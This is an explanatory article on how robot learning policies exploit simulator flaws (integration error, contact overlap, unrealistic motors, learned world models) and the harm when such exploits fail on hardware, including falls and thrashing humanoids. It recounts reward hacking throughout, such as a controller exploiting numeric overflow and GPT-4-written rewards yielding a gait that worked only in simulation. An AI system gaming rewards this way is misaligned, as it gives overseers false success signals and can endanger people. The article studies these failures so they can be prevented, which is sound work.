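Kang and colleagues had already penalized hard landings when they trained the policy that broke the gear, mainly to discourage unphysical exploits. A policy that relies on one very brief, very strong simulated impact will fail if the real impact comes slightly early or late. But reducing the force on the foot did not reliably reduce the load on the gear. Two motors move the hopper's ankle through a closed loop of rods, and the loop can shift more of an impact onto one motor.

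They therefore estimated the load at the joints directly. Whenever the foot touches the ground, the simulator computes a contact impulse $\lambda$, which is force multiplied by time. The calculation has two steps:

$$\tau_{\text{inst}} = \sum_{\text{contacts}} \frac{J^{\mathsf T}\lambda}{\Delta t_{\text{sim}}}, \qquad \tau_{\text{load}} = \frac{1}{\Delta t_{\text{control}}/\Delta t_{\text{sim}}} \sum \left|\tau_{\text{inst}}\right|$$

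Dividing the impulse by the simulator's time step $\Delta t_{\text{sim}}$ gives a force. The matrix $J^{\mathsf T}$, which depends on the robot's pose, converts this force at the foot into torques (turning forces) at the joints. Summing these torques over all points of contact gives the instantaneous load $\tau_{\text{inst}}$. The policy issues a new command every several simulator steps, so the second formula averages the load over the interval between commands, $\Delta t_{\text{control}}$. It averages absolute values so that jolts in opposite directions don't cancel.

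In an invented example, the simulator takes steps of 1 millisecond and the policy issues a command every 10 milliseconds. The foot lands with an impulse of 0.5 newton-seconds in one step, a force of 500 newtons. If the line of the force passes 4 centimetres from the ankle's axis, the load during that step is 20 newton-metres. If the other nine steps carry no load, the average over all ten is only 2 newton-metres. Averaging therefore understates a very short spike, although a gear tooth would bear the full load.

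Kang and colleagues turned this load into a reward term with a *relaxed log barrier*, which changes little within a permitted range, set here at −30 to 30, and falls steeply outside it. Before weighting, the term equals 6.8 points at zero load, 6.2 at a load of 20, and 2.6 at the limit of 30. It drops to −20 at 35 and −67 at 40.

Even this was not enough on its own, because an impact lasts only a few milliseconds. A policy can incur a large penalty for a step or two and still come out ahead if it earns more reward in the rest of the episode, whereas a real robot with a broken gear can't continue. To represent this, Kang and colleagues made the simulator end the episode with a probability of 50% whenever the load exceeds a critical threshold. Each overload then halves the expected remaining reward, and a policy that overloads the joint twice has only a 25% chance of continuing. They chose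 50% rather than certain termination so that the policy could still explore early in training, when it has barely learned to jump and lands badly most of the time.

*Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) deals with the same difficulty differently. In its training, breaking a hardware limit, such as a maximum touchdown speed, always ends the episode. The limits start loose and tighten as the policy improves.

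With the load terms in place, the hopper learned to land on one corner of its foot and roll onto the rest, which spread the impact over a longer time. Its earlier flat-footed landing had let the foot skid and twist unpredictably. On the real robot, the peak torque on the ankle motor at landing fell from about 21 to 17 newton-metres and came later. The robot then completed eight trials without breaking anything.

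The robot had no sensor for contact forces, so Kang and colleagues estimated the two torque figures by comparing the motor's torque with the joint's measured acceleration. The estimates are for the motor's side of the gearbox, so they are not directly comparable with the barrier's limit of 30. The trial counts are only limited evidence of an improvement. If every flip with either policy had a one-in-five chance of breaking the gear, the robot would get through eight flips intact about one time in six. The lower peak and the gentler landing make a real improvement more plausible, but eight flips are too few for a good estimate of how long the gear will last.

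### How soon each problem showed

Anyone watching could see, without instruments, that the soccer robot's leaning gait had failed, and the four-legged runner's fall at 5 metres per second was just as obvious. The gear damage gave no such visible warning. After the hopper's first flip, a task test would have recorded a success and the return on the real robot would have looked good, but one landing later the robot was out of action. In both studies, the engineers learned from a broken part which load mattered, and only then wrote a penalty for it.

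The overload may have been detectable after the first landing, because the calculation behind the figures of 21 and 17 newton-metres uses only the motor's torque and the joint's acceleration. But someone would have had to suspect the ankle gear and know how much load it could take.

Simulation software has since made the motor problem easier to avoid than the gear problem. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), the engine, which Haarnoja and colleagues had used with idealised motors, gained a new motor model in April 2026. The model includes back-EMF and, optionally, a winding resistance that rises with temperature. Google DeepMind notes that Isaac Lab, the software in which 1X trains NEO, also implements the basic envelope. An engineer can find most of the values for the MuJoCo model in a motor's data sheet, but the model has no setting for the load at which a gear breaks.

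Engineers still write such limits by hand for the parts they worry about. *OmniXtreme* (2026), which trains a policy for acrobatic movement on the Unitree G1 humanoid, penalises excessive braking at the knees. It multiplies each knee's torque by its speed to get the braking power, ignores the first 150 watts, divides the remainder by 500 and squares the result. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.25 for braking at 400 watts and 1 at 650 watts. Like the soccer robot's penalty, it applies to the knees but not the hips.

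## Exploits that depend on effects the real world lacks

The exact cause of the soccer robot's forward lean is still unknown, but other researchers have traced unphysical exploits in their own work to specific errors, mostly in how the simulator advances time, separates touching bodies or models motors. When a neural network replaces the simulator's physics, gaps in its training data can also allow such exploits.

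### Free energy from the time step

A physics engine has to work out where each body will be one time step later. The simplest method, *explicit Euler*, assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant throughout the step. A mass on a frictionless spring shows what goes wrong. Let $x$ be its distance from the resting point, $v$ its velocity and $\omega$ its natural frequency in radians per second, so that its acceleration is $-\omega^2 x$. After a step of length $\Delta t$, the method gives

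$$x' = x + v\,\Delta t, \qquad v' = v - \omega^2 x\,\Delta t$$

The energy per kilogram is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$. Substituting the new values gives

$$E' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(v - \omega^2 x\,\Delta t)^2 + \omega^2 (x + v\,\Delta t)^2\right] = \left(1 + (\omega\,\Delta t)^2\right) E$$

When we multiply out the brackets, the two terms containing $xv$ cancel, leaving the old energy plus a fraction $(\omega\,\Delta t)^2$ of it. This fraction is always positive, so the simulated spring gains energy at every step, whereas a real spring without friction would keep its energy constant.

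At 20 radians per second (about three swings a second) and a step of 0.01 seconds, the spring gains 4% more energy per step. After one second, or 100 steps, it has about 50 times its original energy and swings about seven times as wide. Halving the step cuts the gain to 1% per step, so the energy grows only about 7-fold in a second. Frequency has an even stronger effect. At 40 radians per second and the original step, the energy grows nearly three million-fold in a second, so fast movements gain far more spurious energy than slow ones.

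Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, encountered this kind of exploit in the early 1990s while evolving virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. The program repeatedly copied and mutated the best performers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the simulator at first used a simple Euler method to calculate motion, which worked well for ordinary movement. When Sims selected for fast swimming, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Nobody built these creatures, but real water would not have given them this push. The version Sims published used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary.

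The table compares four methods on the spring above, with $\omega\,\Delta t = 0.2$.

| Method | How it computes a step | Energy after one second, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | Position and velocity both from the old values | 50 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | Velocity first, then position from the new velocity | Between 0.8 and 1.2, with no upward trend |
| Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | Averages four estimates within the step | Just under 1 |
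| Implicit Euler | Position and velocity both from the new values, by solving an equation | 0.02 |

Semi-implicit Euler takes no more computation than explicit Euler and differs only in the order of the two updates. On the spring, it exactly preserves the quantity $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2 - \omega^2 x v\,\Delta t$, which stays close to twice the energy, so the energy fluctuates but can't keep growing. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* lists semi-implicit Euler as the engine's default. MuJoCo has two implicit methods and a Runge-Kutta method alongside its Euler option. The documentation of featherstone, a small robotics library, recommends explicit Euler only for debugging. A policy trained in a current engine is therefore unlikely to find the integration error that Sims's swimmers exploited.

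The newer methods also have weaknesses. ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II*, part of the manual for a biomechanics simulator, warns that semi-implicit Euler is unstable for stiff systems. For the spring, the energy grows without limit once $\omega\,\Delta t$ exceeds 2. With a step of 0.01 seconds, that threshold is 200 radians per second, which a light foot on a stiff joint controller could reach. Implicit Euler instead removes energy, so a policy can look steady in simulation and then shake on the real robot.

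Lehman and colleagues also describe a 1997 experiment in which a researcher named Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which the scoring formula treated as a very gentle landing. On a real carrier, the same command would have called for an enormous force on the aircraft and its pilot.

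Lehman and colleagues gathered these stories by asking researchers for surprising results, and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. The collection is good evidence that such exploits happen, but it doesn't show how often.

### Free energy from overlapping bodies

When simulated bodies overlap between two contact checks, the engine pushes them apart, and the push can create energy. Suppose a foot of mass $m$ reaches the floor at speed $v$ exactly as a step begins. The floor exerts no force on it until the next check, when it is already $v\,\Delta t$ deep. If the engine models the contact as a spring of stiffness $k$, the spring now holds $\tfrac{1}{2}k(v\,\Delta t)^2$ of energy, although the foot has not slowed down. This is a fraction $(\omega\,\Delta t)^2$ of the foot's kinetic energy, where $\omega^2 = k/m$. The Euler calculation gave the same fraction.

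A better integrator doesn't entirely solve the problem. With semi-implicit Euler, an undamped spring and $\omega\,\Delta t = 0.5$, this foot leaves the floor with about 4% more energy than it had on landing. A foot that lands at a different point within the time step can lose a similar amount. Over many randomly timed bounces, the gains and losses may largely cancel, but training can select the timing that gains energy. Damping in the contact model can absorb the surplus.

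Engines that treat bodies as perfectly rigid can produce much larger pushes. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a drinks can that a robot had placed in a basket. PhysX, the engine behind Nvidia's Isaac software, wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall, typically of 21.5 millimetres. Removing that much overlap in a single step of 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second. MuJoCo, which treats contacts as slightly soft, took about 39 milliseconds to separate the same two objects in a test without a robot, so it rarely threw the can. Settings matter as much as the choice of engine. The Bullet engine pushed the can out of a 20-millimetre overlap at about 1 metre per second by default, and at about 10 metres per second with its error correction turned up.

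These ejections mostly spoiled the robot's work, so they were accidents rather than exploits. They become exploits when a policy can cause the overlap and benefit from the push. Lehman and colleagues describe an example from Cheney and colleagues, who evolved both the bodies and the movements of soft simulated robots. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that they would be more stable. Evolution produced robots of only a few cells, which the simulator therefore modelled less accurately. Their undersides sank into the ground between checks, and the corrective force made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers responded by setting a larger minimum body size, adding damping at the ground and changing how the simulator chose its time step.

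Some of the creatures Sims selected for jumping had also learned to exploit contact, by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. A policy can exploit a fault like this without overlapping the ground, so a more accurate floor would not have prevented the exploit.

Overlap between bodies can also help a robot finish a task even when it adds no energy. *Midas* (2022) compares its simulator, which prevents bodies from intersecting, with Bullet on a task where a policy puts an object into a container. Many of the successes in Bullet ended with the object partly inside the container's wall. A real wall would stop the object, so the same movement could jam it against the rim. The paper makes this comparison only in simulation.

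Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, tried to train this behaviour away before moving to a real arm. Their robot had to fit pegs into holes with only 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres to spare, so an overlap of a millimetre would turn an impossible fit into an easy one. In every training episode, their program sampled 1,000 points on and inside the peg and measured how deeply any of them entered the material around the hole. If the deepest overlap exceeded 1 millimetre, the learning algorithm ignored the episode. Otherwise it multiplied the return by

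$$1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{d}{\epsilon}\right)$$

where $d$ is the deepest overlap and $\epsilon$ sets how quickly the penalty grows. An episode with no overlap keeps its full return, and one where $d$ equals $\epsilon$ keeps 24% of it.

Policies trained with both rules inserted the peg in 85% to 88% of simulated trials, whether or not Tang and colleagues counted successes that involved overlap. Policies trained with one rule or neither stayed below 40% even when every success counted. This suggests that overlap hindered learning in their task more than it offered a reliable shortcut. On the real arm, the full system succeeded in 83% to 99% of trials, depending on the task. Tang and colleagues don't report any hardware tests of policies trained without the rules, so how much the rules helped there is unknown.

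*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) provides more direct evidence from hardware, using a robot that assembled a nut, a rod and a gear on a standard test board. Policies transferred better to the real robot when they grasped the part cleanly and inserted it directly than when they exploited the simulator's contact dynamics. The paper reports this as a consistent lesson across tasks but does not give separate success rates for the two groups.

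Contact exploits depend on simulator settings that engineers often choose for speed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists overlap between objects, false impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. It attributes them to the time step, the shapes used for collision checks, the solver's tolerance and the softness of contacts. Simplifying any of these to speed up training may create an exploit that the slower simulator didn't have.

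### Jittering feet and impossible commands

A policy can also perform better in simulation than on the real robot because the simulated motors lack realistic limits. Shin and colleagues trained a four-legged runner without a torque-speed envelope, and it fell on the treadmill for this reason. In other cases, the problem is how quickly a joint responds or what position the policy can command.

In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a physical version of a popular simulated test robot. The Open Ant weighs 1.2 kilograms and has four legs, with two motors in each. Its reward is the distance it moves in the required direction, whether it walks or slides. In early experiments, some policies trained in MuJoCo earned high rewards by switching the leg commands rapidly between extremes, which made the feet jitter and the simulated robot slide forward. On the real robot, the same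 commands produced no forward motion.

To fix the problem, Lupu and colleagues sent rapid commands to the simulated robot and adjusted the softness and damping of its contacts until it no longer slid. Its joint controller still reacted too aggressively to small errors, so they added a lag with a time constant of 0.12 seconds to the simulated motors. If the lag behaves like a simple low-pass filter, it reduces a jitter of ten cycles a second to about 13% of the commanded size, but leaves a stride of one cycle a second at about 80%. The exploit depended on both the motors and the contact model, because the motors made the jitter possible and the contact model turned it into forward motion. Lupu and colleagues didn't publish rewards or speeds for it.

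Their later policies, trained without domain randomization, did walk on the real robot. The ten they chose had simulated speeds of 13 to 23 centimetres per second, and all ten moved in the right direction. However, the fastest in simulation was only the sixth fastest on hardware. Nobody has shown that its lead in simulation came from an exploit, but the mismatch suggests that the simulator still contains errors that policies could learn to exploit.

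SwingBot is a 10-kilogram humanoid that swings from bar to bar on hooks attached to its wrists. As on the KAIST hopper, the policy sets target joint angles and a simple controller turns them into torques:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q$ is the joint's current angle, $\dot{q}$ is its speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed stiffness and damping values. The target in this formula can be an angle the joint cannot reach. In an invented example, a joint with a limit of 1.5 radians is at rest at 1.4 radians, and its stiffness is 20 newton-metres per radian. A target of 2.4 radians produces 20 newton-metres of torque. If the program first clips the target to the joint's limit, the torque is 2 newton-metres.

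In *SwingBot*, Xiong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) clipped the targets to the measured joint limits, both in training and on the real robot. The simulated robot completed the task with or without clipping, but without it the simulator could produce different torques at nearly the same joint positions. They say this behaviour does not transfer to the real controller. Their claim that clipping is necessary for successful transfer rests on engineering judgement, because they report no hardware results for an unclipped policy.

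With clipping, the real robot completed 26 of 28 swings under normal conditions, and three of five attempts reached the full eight swings. Across all the real trials, failures generally came after several swings, when the shoulder motors had heated up and could no longer deliver enough torque. Clipping removed the impossible positions but did not account for heat or the motors' torque-speed envelope.

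### A learned simulator that almost never imagined a fall

In all the cases so far, people wrote the simulator's rules by hand. A *world model*, or learned simulator, is instead a neural network trained on recordings to predict a robot's state after each command. The program feeds each prediction back into the network to get the next one, and a policy can train on the resulting predicted movement. The network contains no explicit law of gravity or contact, so it can predict almost anything in situations the recordings never covered.

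In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined one such system, the Robotic World Model for the four-legged ANYmal D. Singh rebuilt its network and trained new copies on the data released with it, 10,000 rows covering 200 seconds of simulated walking on flat ground. The robot never falls in this data, so the part of the network that predicts when an episode should end in a fall had no examples to learn from.

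The policies trained inside three of these copies earned imagined returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained inside the originally released network. The three policies with higher returns had learned movements that would make the robot fall, but the network kept predicting that it was still on its feet, so the reward continued. At most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, or about one, ended in a fall. When Singh tested the policies in physics, these three fell in all 80 episodes, while the policy from the released network fell in 10%.

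Those 80 episodes ran in MuJoCo, in a model of the robot that Singh built by hand, and no part of the audit used a real ANYmal. Some of the falls could therefore come from differences between Singh's model and the simulator that produced the recordings. To check the model, Singh first used it to run a policy that the system's developers had already trained. That policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes, so flaws in the model are unlikely to explain all the falls.

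In Singh's measurements, the failed policies' imagined states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy. Even when Singh gave the networks the true history leading up to a fall in physics, the networks predicted the fall within the last 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

More data alone did not fix this. Singh generated 6 million further steps in MuJoCo, including random and heavily disturbed movement, and trained new networks on them. The training program also subtracted points whenever five versions of the prediction disagreed, a common way of keeping a policy near familiar states. In one of these networks, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end the imagined episode as soon as possible, and the average episode shrank from 228 steps to 1. A guard against one exploit can therefore encourage another.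 The result doesn't show that broader data can't help, because Singh later found flaws in how these networks had been trained.

The problem also occurs in tasks other than walking. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four released world models and found that they often predicted something resembling success for attempts that had verifiably failed. After the researchers trained a model further on successful demonstrations alone, 90% of its predictions for failed attempts on a physical arm still looked like successes. Adding failures to the training data cut this to 33%. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that in several comparison runs, a policy trained on such predictions partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high reward in the model. The researchers warn that continued training can raise the score in the model while real success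 falls, and they suggest using real trials to decide when to stop.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a sufficiently good model could avoid the problem altogether. It counts a model as exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_s(\pi) > J_s(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_r(\pi') > J_r(\pi)$$

In other words, $\pi$ scores higher in the simulator, but $\pi'$ scores higher in reality. The Open Ant's policies changed order in this way, if the measured speeds reflect their true averages. The paper proves that among all policies whose behaviour may change over time, such a pair always exists, unless the model and reality order every pair of policies the same way or all policies have the same value in one of them. The result also applies to hand-written simulators, since they too predict the next state from the current one.

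The theorem doesn't establish how much worse $\pi$ is in reality, or whether training will find it. Two policies that differ by a millimetre per hour would satisfy the definition. The paper therefore defines a relaxed version that ignores small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which a model is safe from larger ones. Singh found in practice that good average accuracy is no guarantee. One network predicted the test physics more accurately than the released one at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead, yet the developers' policy fell in 39% of the episodes that network generated, and in none of those the released network generated.

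### Why most lose their advantage at once, and some do not

An unphysical exploit usually earns extra reward throughout the episode, because training tends to produce a policy that uses a rewarding error as often as possible. This makes the exploit easier to notice on hardware. The Open Ant's jitter moved the simulated robot forward at every step, so it was obvious within seconds that the real robot was not moving forward. Any trial that measures distance would reveal the failure without special instruments, even if no one suspected the cause.

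This holds even when the error affects only conditions that ordinary behaviour never produces. The arithmetic in Feldt's simulator was wrong only for enormous forces, which no sensible controller would apply, but the evolved controllers applied them to get a perfect score. An exploit can go undetected in a first trial only if it rarely occurs under the trained policy, which is most likely when something outside the policy's control triggers it.

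Suppose the imaginary home robot jams its toe into stairs only when it needs to recover from a stumble, and otherwise climbs normally. In training, the recovery earns reward by preventing simulated falls. On real stairs, the robot passes every trial in which it doesn't stumble. Its return in those trials almost exactly matches the simulated return, and observers can't tell from its normal gait that the recovery would fail.

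The number of trials needed to expose such a policy depends on how often the trigger occurs. If it occurs independently in a fraction $p$ of trials, the chance of missing it in all of $n$ trials is

$$(1-p)^n$$

No published measurement gives $p$ for a trained exploit of this kind on a real robot. The nearest figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who found contact errors in 80 of 2,060 simulated episodes, or 3.9%. These were mostly accidents that the policy had not learned to use, but they show how unevenly a simulator's errors can occur. At a rate of 3.9%, there is a 45% chance that the error would not appear in 20 trials, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require 76. If a trigger occurs once in 1,000 trials, the same 95% chance would require about 3,000.

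The rate also varied widely between tasks. Five tasks, all involving putting an object into a thin-walled container, accounted for 59 of the 80 episodes. The rate was 23% in those tasks and about 1% in the other 45. An engineer who tested only the other 45 would have concluded that the error hardly mattered, but a robot that puts things into baskets all day would constantly meet the same conditions as in the five container tasks.

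Some rare exploits do no harm because the conditions for them never arise in reality. *PlayWorld* suggests that a policy may learn responses to imagined situations that real physics would never produce, and that these responses may then have little effect on the robot. The home robot's toe-jamming is different because real robots do stumble. The simulator is wrong only about what happens next, so the policy responds to a real stumble in a way that works only in simulation.

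## When a failed exploit still does harm

The Open Ant's jittering gait failed almost harmlessly. The small robot made no headway, so the only loss was the time spent on training. Other unphysical exploits can do more harm when they fail, because the policy still drives the motors, and how much harm they do depends on the robot.

An exploit can fail on hardware in at least four ways. The robot may make no useful movement, like the Open Ant. Its electronics may cut the power to protect the motors. It may fall. It may also move violently, because the policy has reached a state that was absent from its training and outputs large, unsuitable commands. One failure can also lead to another, since a power cut that lets a four-legged robot sink to the floor can topple a two-legged one.

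### Failed policies on a four-legged robot

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports several of these failures on the Unitree Go1, the small four-legged robot that As and colleagues also used. The method, also called DrEureka, uses a language model, GPT-4, to write the reward and choose the ranges for domain randomization, which engineers usually do by hand. The robot's task was to run forward at 2 metres per second. GPT-4 wrote a batch of reward formulas, a program trained a policy with each one in simulation, and GPT-4 then used the results to try to write a better batch.

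This loop selects for a high simulated score, and Ma and colleagues point out that a policy can often get one by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally. They therefore added safety instructions to the prompt, saying that the robot should keep its torso level and about 34 centimetres off the ground, move its legs smoothly and avoid the ends of its joints' ranges. To test whether these instructions mattered, they also ran the loop without them. The table shows the speeds of the two resulting policies, both trained without domain randomization.

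| Prompt for the reward | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety instructions | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |
| With safety instructions | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

The reward written without the instructions added points for forward speed and subtracted them for sudden changes of command and rotation of the body. It had no term for height. The simulated robot learned to run while dragging three feet and its hip along the ground, and the real one fell on its face at the starting line. Ma and colleagues describe this gait as exploiting the simulation but do not identify the error that made dragging so fast. An error in how the simulator modeled friction or contact seems likely.

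The reward written with the instructions was the product of five scores, each at most 1. The score for height was $e^{-5|h - 0.34|}$, where $h$ is the height of the torso in metres. A robot that ran with its torso 20 centimetres too low would get 0.37 for height, and so would lose 63% of its reward at any speed.

A second set of experiments kept this safer reward and changed only the domain randomization. In DrEureka's normal procedure, a program varies one simulator setting at a time and records the values at which the first policy still works. GPT-4 then chooses narrower ranges within those bounds. Sixteen policies trained this way averaged 1.66 metres per second on a real 5-metre track, and the best reached 1.83.

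Ma and colleagues then withheld the bounds or replaced them with uselessly wide ones, such as up to 10 kilograms of added or removed mass. In each case, 15 of the 16 policies behaved jerkily and dangerously on the real robot, and many immediately tripped the protection that cuts motor power. They scored these trials as 0 metres per second. The group averages of 0.09 and 0.08 imply that the one remaining policy in each group ran at about 1.4 and 1.3 metres per second, respectively.

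These jerky policies were probably not simulator exploits, because the badly chosen ranges had also made training difficult in simulation. But domain randomization is a standard remedy for unphysical exploits, and with these ranges it produced policies that looked more dangerous than the one that fell at the starting line, even with a careful reward. The speed measurements do not show this difference, because a robot that falls over and one that thrashes until its power cuts out both score zero.

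Some methods tune the ranges by repeatedly trying policies on the real robot. Ma and colleagues tested one that began with random ranges, and after 16 policies the robot's speed was also 0 metres per second. They note that such methods require people to run intermediate policies that can be unsafe.

When Ma and colleagues trained policies across the full width of the bounds, including friction values from 0 to 10, the real robot ran at an average of 1.43 metres per second, but its hip motors exerted more torque than under DrEureka's own policies. They attribute this to the wide ranges, especially for friction, which they say led the policies to use excessive force. They show the torque readings in a histogram, without a summary number, and report no damage. These policies would have passed a test of the task, so a poor choice of ranges can overwork the motors even when it doesn't cause an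 obvious failure.

### The energy of a fall

The Go1 had only a short way to fall. The energy that a falling robot releases is roughly

$$E = mgh$$

where $m$ is its mass, $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared and $h$ is the height of its centre of mass. This slightly overstates the energy, because the centre of mass of a robot lying down is still some centimetres above the floor. It also leaves out the energy of any movement before the fall. A 70-kilogram robot running at 3 metres per second would bring another 315 joules.

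If a robot topples about its feet like a uniform rod of length $L$, its potential energy $mgL/2$ turns into rotational energy, and its head reaches the floor at a speed of $\sqrt{3gL}$, which depends only on the robot's height.

The table applies both formulas to five robots, with the centre of mass about halfway up. The data for Disney Research's two-legged robot come from Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Crash Course*, and those for the Unitree H1 humanoid from New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?*

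| Robot | Mass | Height of centre of mass | Fall energy | Speed of head at floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's soccer robot | 3.5 kg | 0.25 m | 9 J | 3.9 m/s |
| Disney Research's biped | 16.2 kg | 0.42 m | 67 J | 5.0 m/s |
| 1X's NEO | 29.9 kg | 0.84 m | 250 J | 7.0 m/s |
| Unitree H1 | 47 kg | 0.90 m | 415 J | 7.3 m/s |
| A hypothetical 70 kg humanoid | 70 kg | 0.90 m | 620 J | 7.3 m/s |

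When it falls, the 70-kilogram humanoid releases about 72 times as much energy as the soccer robot, because it has 20 times the mass and its centre of mass is 3.6 times as high. A one-kilogram bag of sugar would release the soccer robot's 9 joules if it fell from a kitchen worktop, but it would have to fall from 63 metres to release the humanoid's 620 joules. A person hit by the falling humanoid would not absorb all of this energy, but could still absorb far more than the soccer robot releases.

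For robots with the same shape and materials, mass grows with the cube of height, so fall energy grows with the fourth power. Doubling the height multiplies the energy by 16. Designers can make a taller robot lighter than this rule implies. A copy of the soccer robot enlarged to NEO's height would weigh about 125 kilograms, four times as much as NEO.

Research on small robots is therefore better evidence of which exploits training will find on large robots than of how much harm those exploits will do. If training finds a forward lean that makes a 3.5-kilogram robot fall, it may well find something similar for a 70-kilogram robot, because the cause lies in the simulator and the reward. The soccer team could reasonably treat three falls in 13 turning trials as a performance problem because each involved only 9 joules, but a fall at 620 joules could injure someone.

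Methods for softening a fall may not work on larger robots either. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *SafeFall* that small robots are strong enough for their weight to break a fall with their hands, but the impact would destroy the delicate mechanisms in a full-sized humanoid's hands.

### Policies trained to fall

SafeFall adds two networks to a humanoid's usual controller. The first monitors the robot's tilt and joints and predicts whether a fall has become unavoidable. When it predicts a fall, the second takes control to limit the damage.

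Meng and colleagues trained the predictor on simulated walks disturbed in six ways, including pushes, trips, slips and delays. Another was a mismatch between the robot's actual dynamics and those it had trained with, which is what a policy faces when its unphysical exploit fails. They varied the stiffness and damping of the joints from a fifth of normal to three times normal, and shifted the centre of mass by 10 centimetres.

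The predictor warned of falls an average of 0.41 seconds before impact and misclassified 0.06% of stable states as falls. The test data came from disturbed walking, and the errors probably cluster around stumbles. If they were evenly spread, the robot would throw itself down about every half minute, because the predictor runs 50 times a second. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the predictor raised no false alarms in controlled push tests.

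The reward for the falling policy is a damage model, a set of rules that turns simulated forces into a damage score. It multiplies the force on each part of the body by a weight: 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. Other terms penalise overloaded joints. The table shows averages over more than 5,000 simulated falls. In damping mode, a common default, the joints only resist movement.

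| Measure | Keeps trying to walk | Damping mode | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak contact force | 4,036 N | 3,138 N | 1,279 N |
| Peak joint torque | 613 N·m | 304 N·m | 132 N·m |
| Falls that struck protected parts | 99% | 56% | 0.7% |

Meng and colleagues' headline result is that SafeFall reduces contact force by 68.3% and joint torque by 78.4% compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping mode, the reductions are 59% and 57%. On the real G1, they used motion capture to measure the peak impulse over 100 milliseconds, which fell from 367.1 newton-seconds in damping mode to 286.1 with SafeFall, a reduction of 22.1%. In simulation, the peak impulse within one time step fell by 18%, which is consistent with the real result, although the time windows differ. Nobody has measured the larger reduction in contact force on hardware.

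Strauch and colleagues trained Disney's 16.2-kilogram robot to fall softly and finish in a pose that an artist or engineer had chosen. In one simulated test, they treated a battery pack on its back as fragile and counted impacts on it five times as heavily as impacts on other parts. This cut the impact force exceeded in only 5% of falls from 3,322 to 811 newtons, and in at least half of the falls the battery took no force, but the robot finished slightly further from the chosen pose. They also knocked the real robot over with a stick, using ten target poses. It remained fully functional, but they did not measure the forces in these falls.

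Both teams had to correct for the kind of contact errors that produce unphysical exploits. Neighbouring parts of SafeFall's simulated robot overlapped slightly, which made the physics engine produce enormous forces. Meng and colleagues left these forces out of the reward. Strauch and colleagues capped forces at 10,000 newtons during training for a similar reason. Without such corrections, a policy could learn to avoid impacts that would never happen on a real robot.

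Both methods protect the robot, and neither damage model includes a person or a limit on contact force for people. The weights reflect which parts break easily or cost a lot to replace. SafeFall's policy braces with the elbows, which have the lowest weight, and sometimes turns the waist by 180 degrees. If a child were standing beside the robot, an elbow could strike the child without lowering the reward. The child's safety would then be an unmodelled limit, and a policy trained to fall safely could be a physically valid exploit. A softer landing might be gentler on someone underneath, but neither team tested this.

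SafeFall also works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. Meng and colleagues say it cannot adequately handle stairs or ledges, where falls often do the most damage.

### Humanoids that thrashed or collapsed

Several videos from 2025 and 2026 show humanoids moving violently or falling near people. They show what a failing robot can do, but the cause is unknown in most cases, and nobody has published evidence that any of the incidents resulted from a simulator exploit.

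A video that spread in May 2025 shows a Unitree H1 hanging from a crane in a Chinese factory. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, describes how the robot suddenly flailed its arms and legs and knocked over equipment while two men backed away. According to heise's *Malfunction*, one of the men repositioned the support and switched the robot off, and nobody was hurt. Heise presumes an error in the code, while New Atlas reports a theory that a tether at the robot's head made it register a fall and try to correct it. Unitree had confirmed neither explanation when New Atlas published its article.

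A second H1 video, from July 2025, has a more specific explanation. It shows a robot belonging to the robot-combat company REK thrashing while hanging from a crane. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Cix Liv of REK blamed human error, as the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Nobody has independently verified the clip, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Ngo writes that the whole apparatus crashed to the ground, but Fox News' *Viral rogue robot sparks new AI safety fears* says the crane nearly collapsed.

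Liv's explanation is physically plausible. Normally, when a balance policy extends a leg, the floor pushes back and helps right the body. In mid-air, the same command only swings the leg, so the tilt remains and the policy may respond with still larger commands. This would be violent motion in a state that training had not covered. It would not be a simulator exploit, because a perfectly accurate simulator could have produced the same policy if the robot always had its feet on the floor during training.

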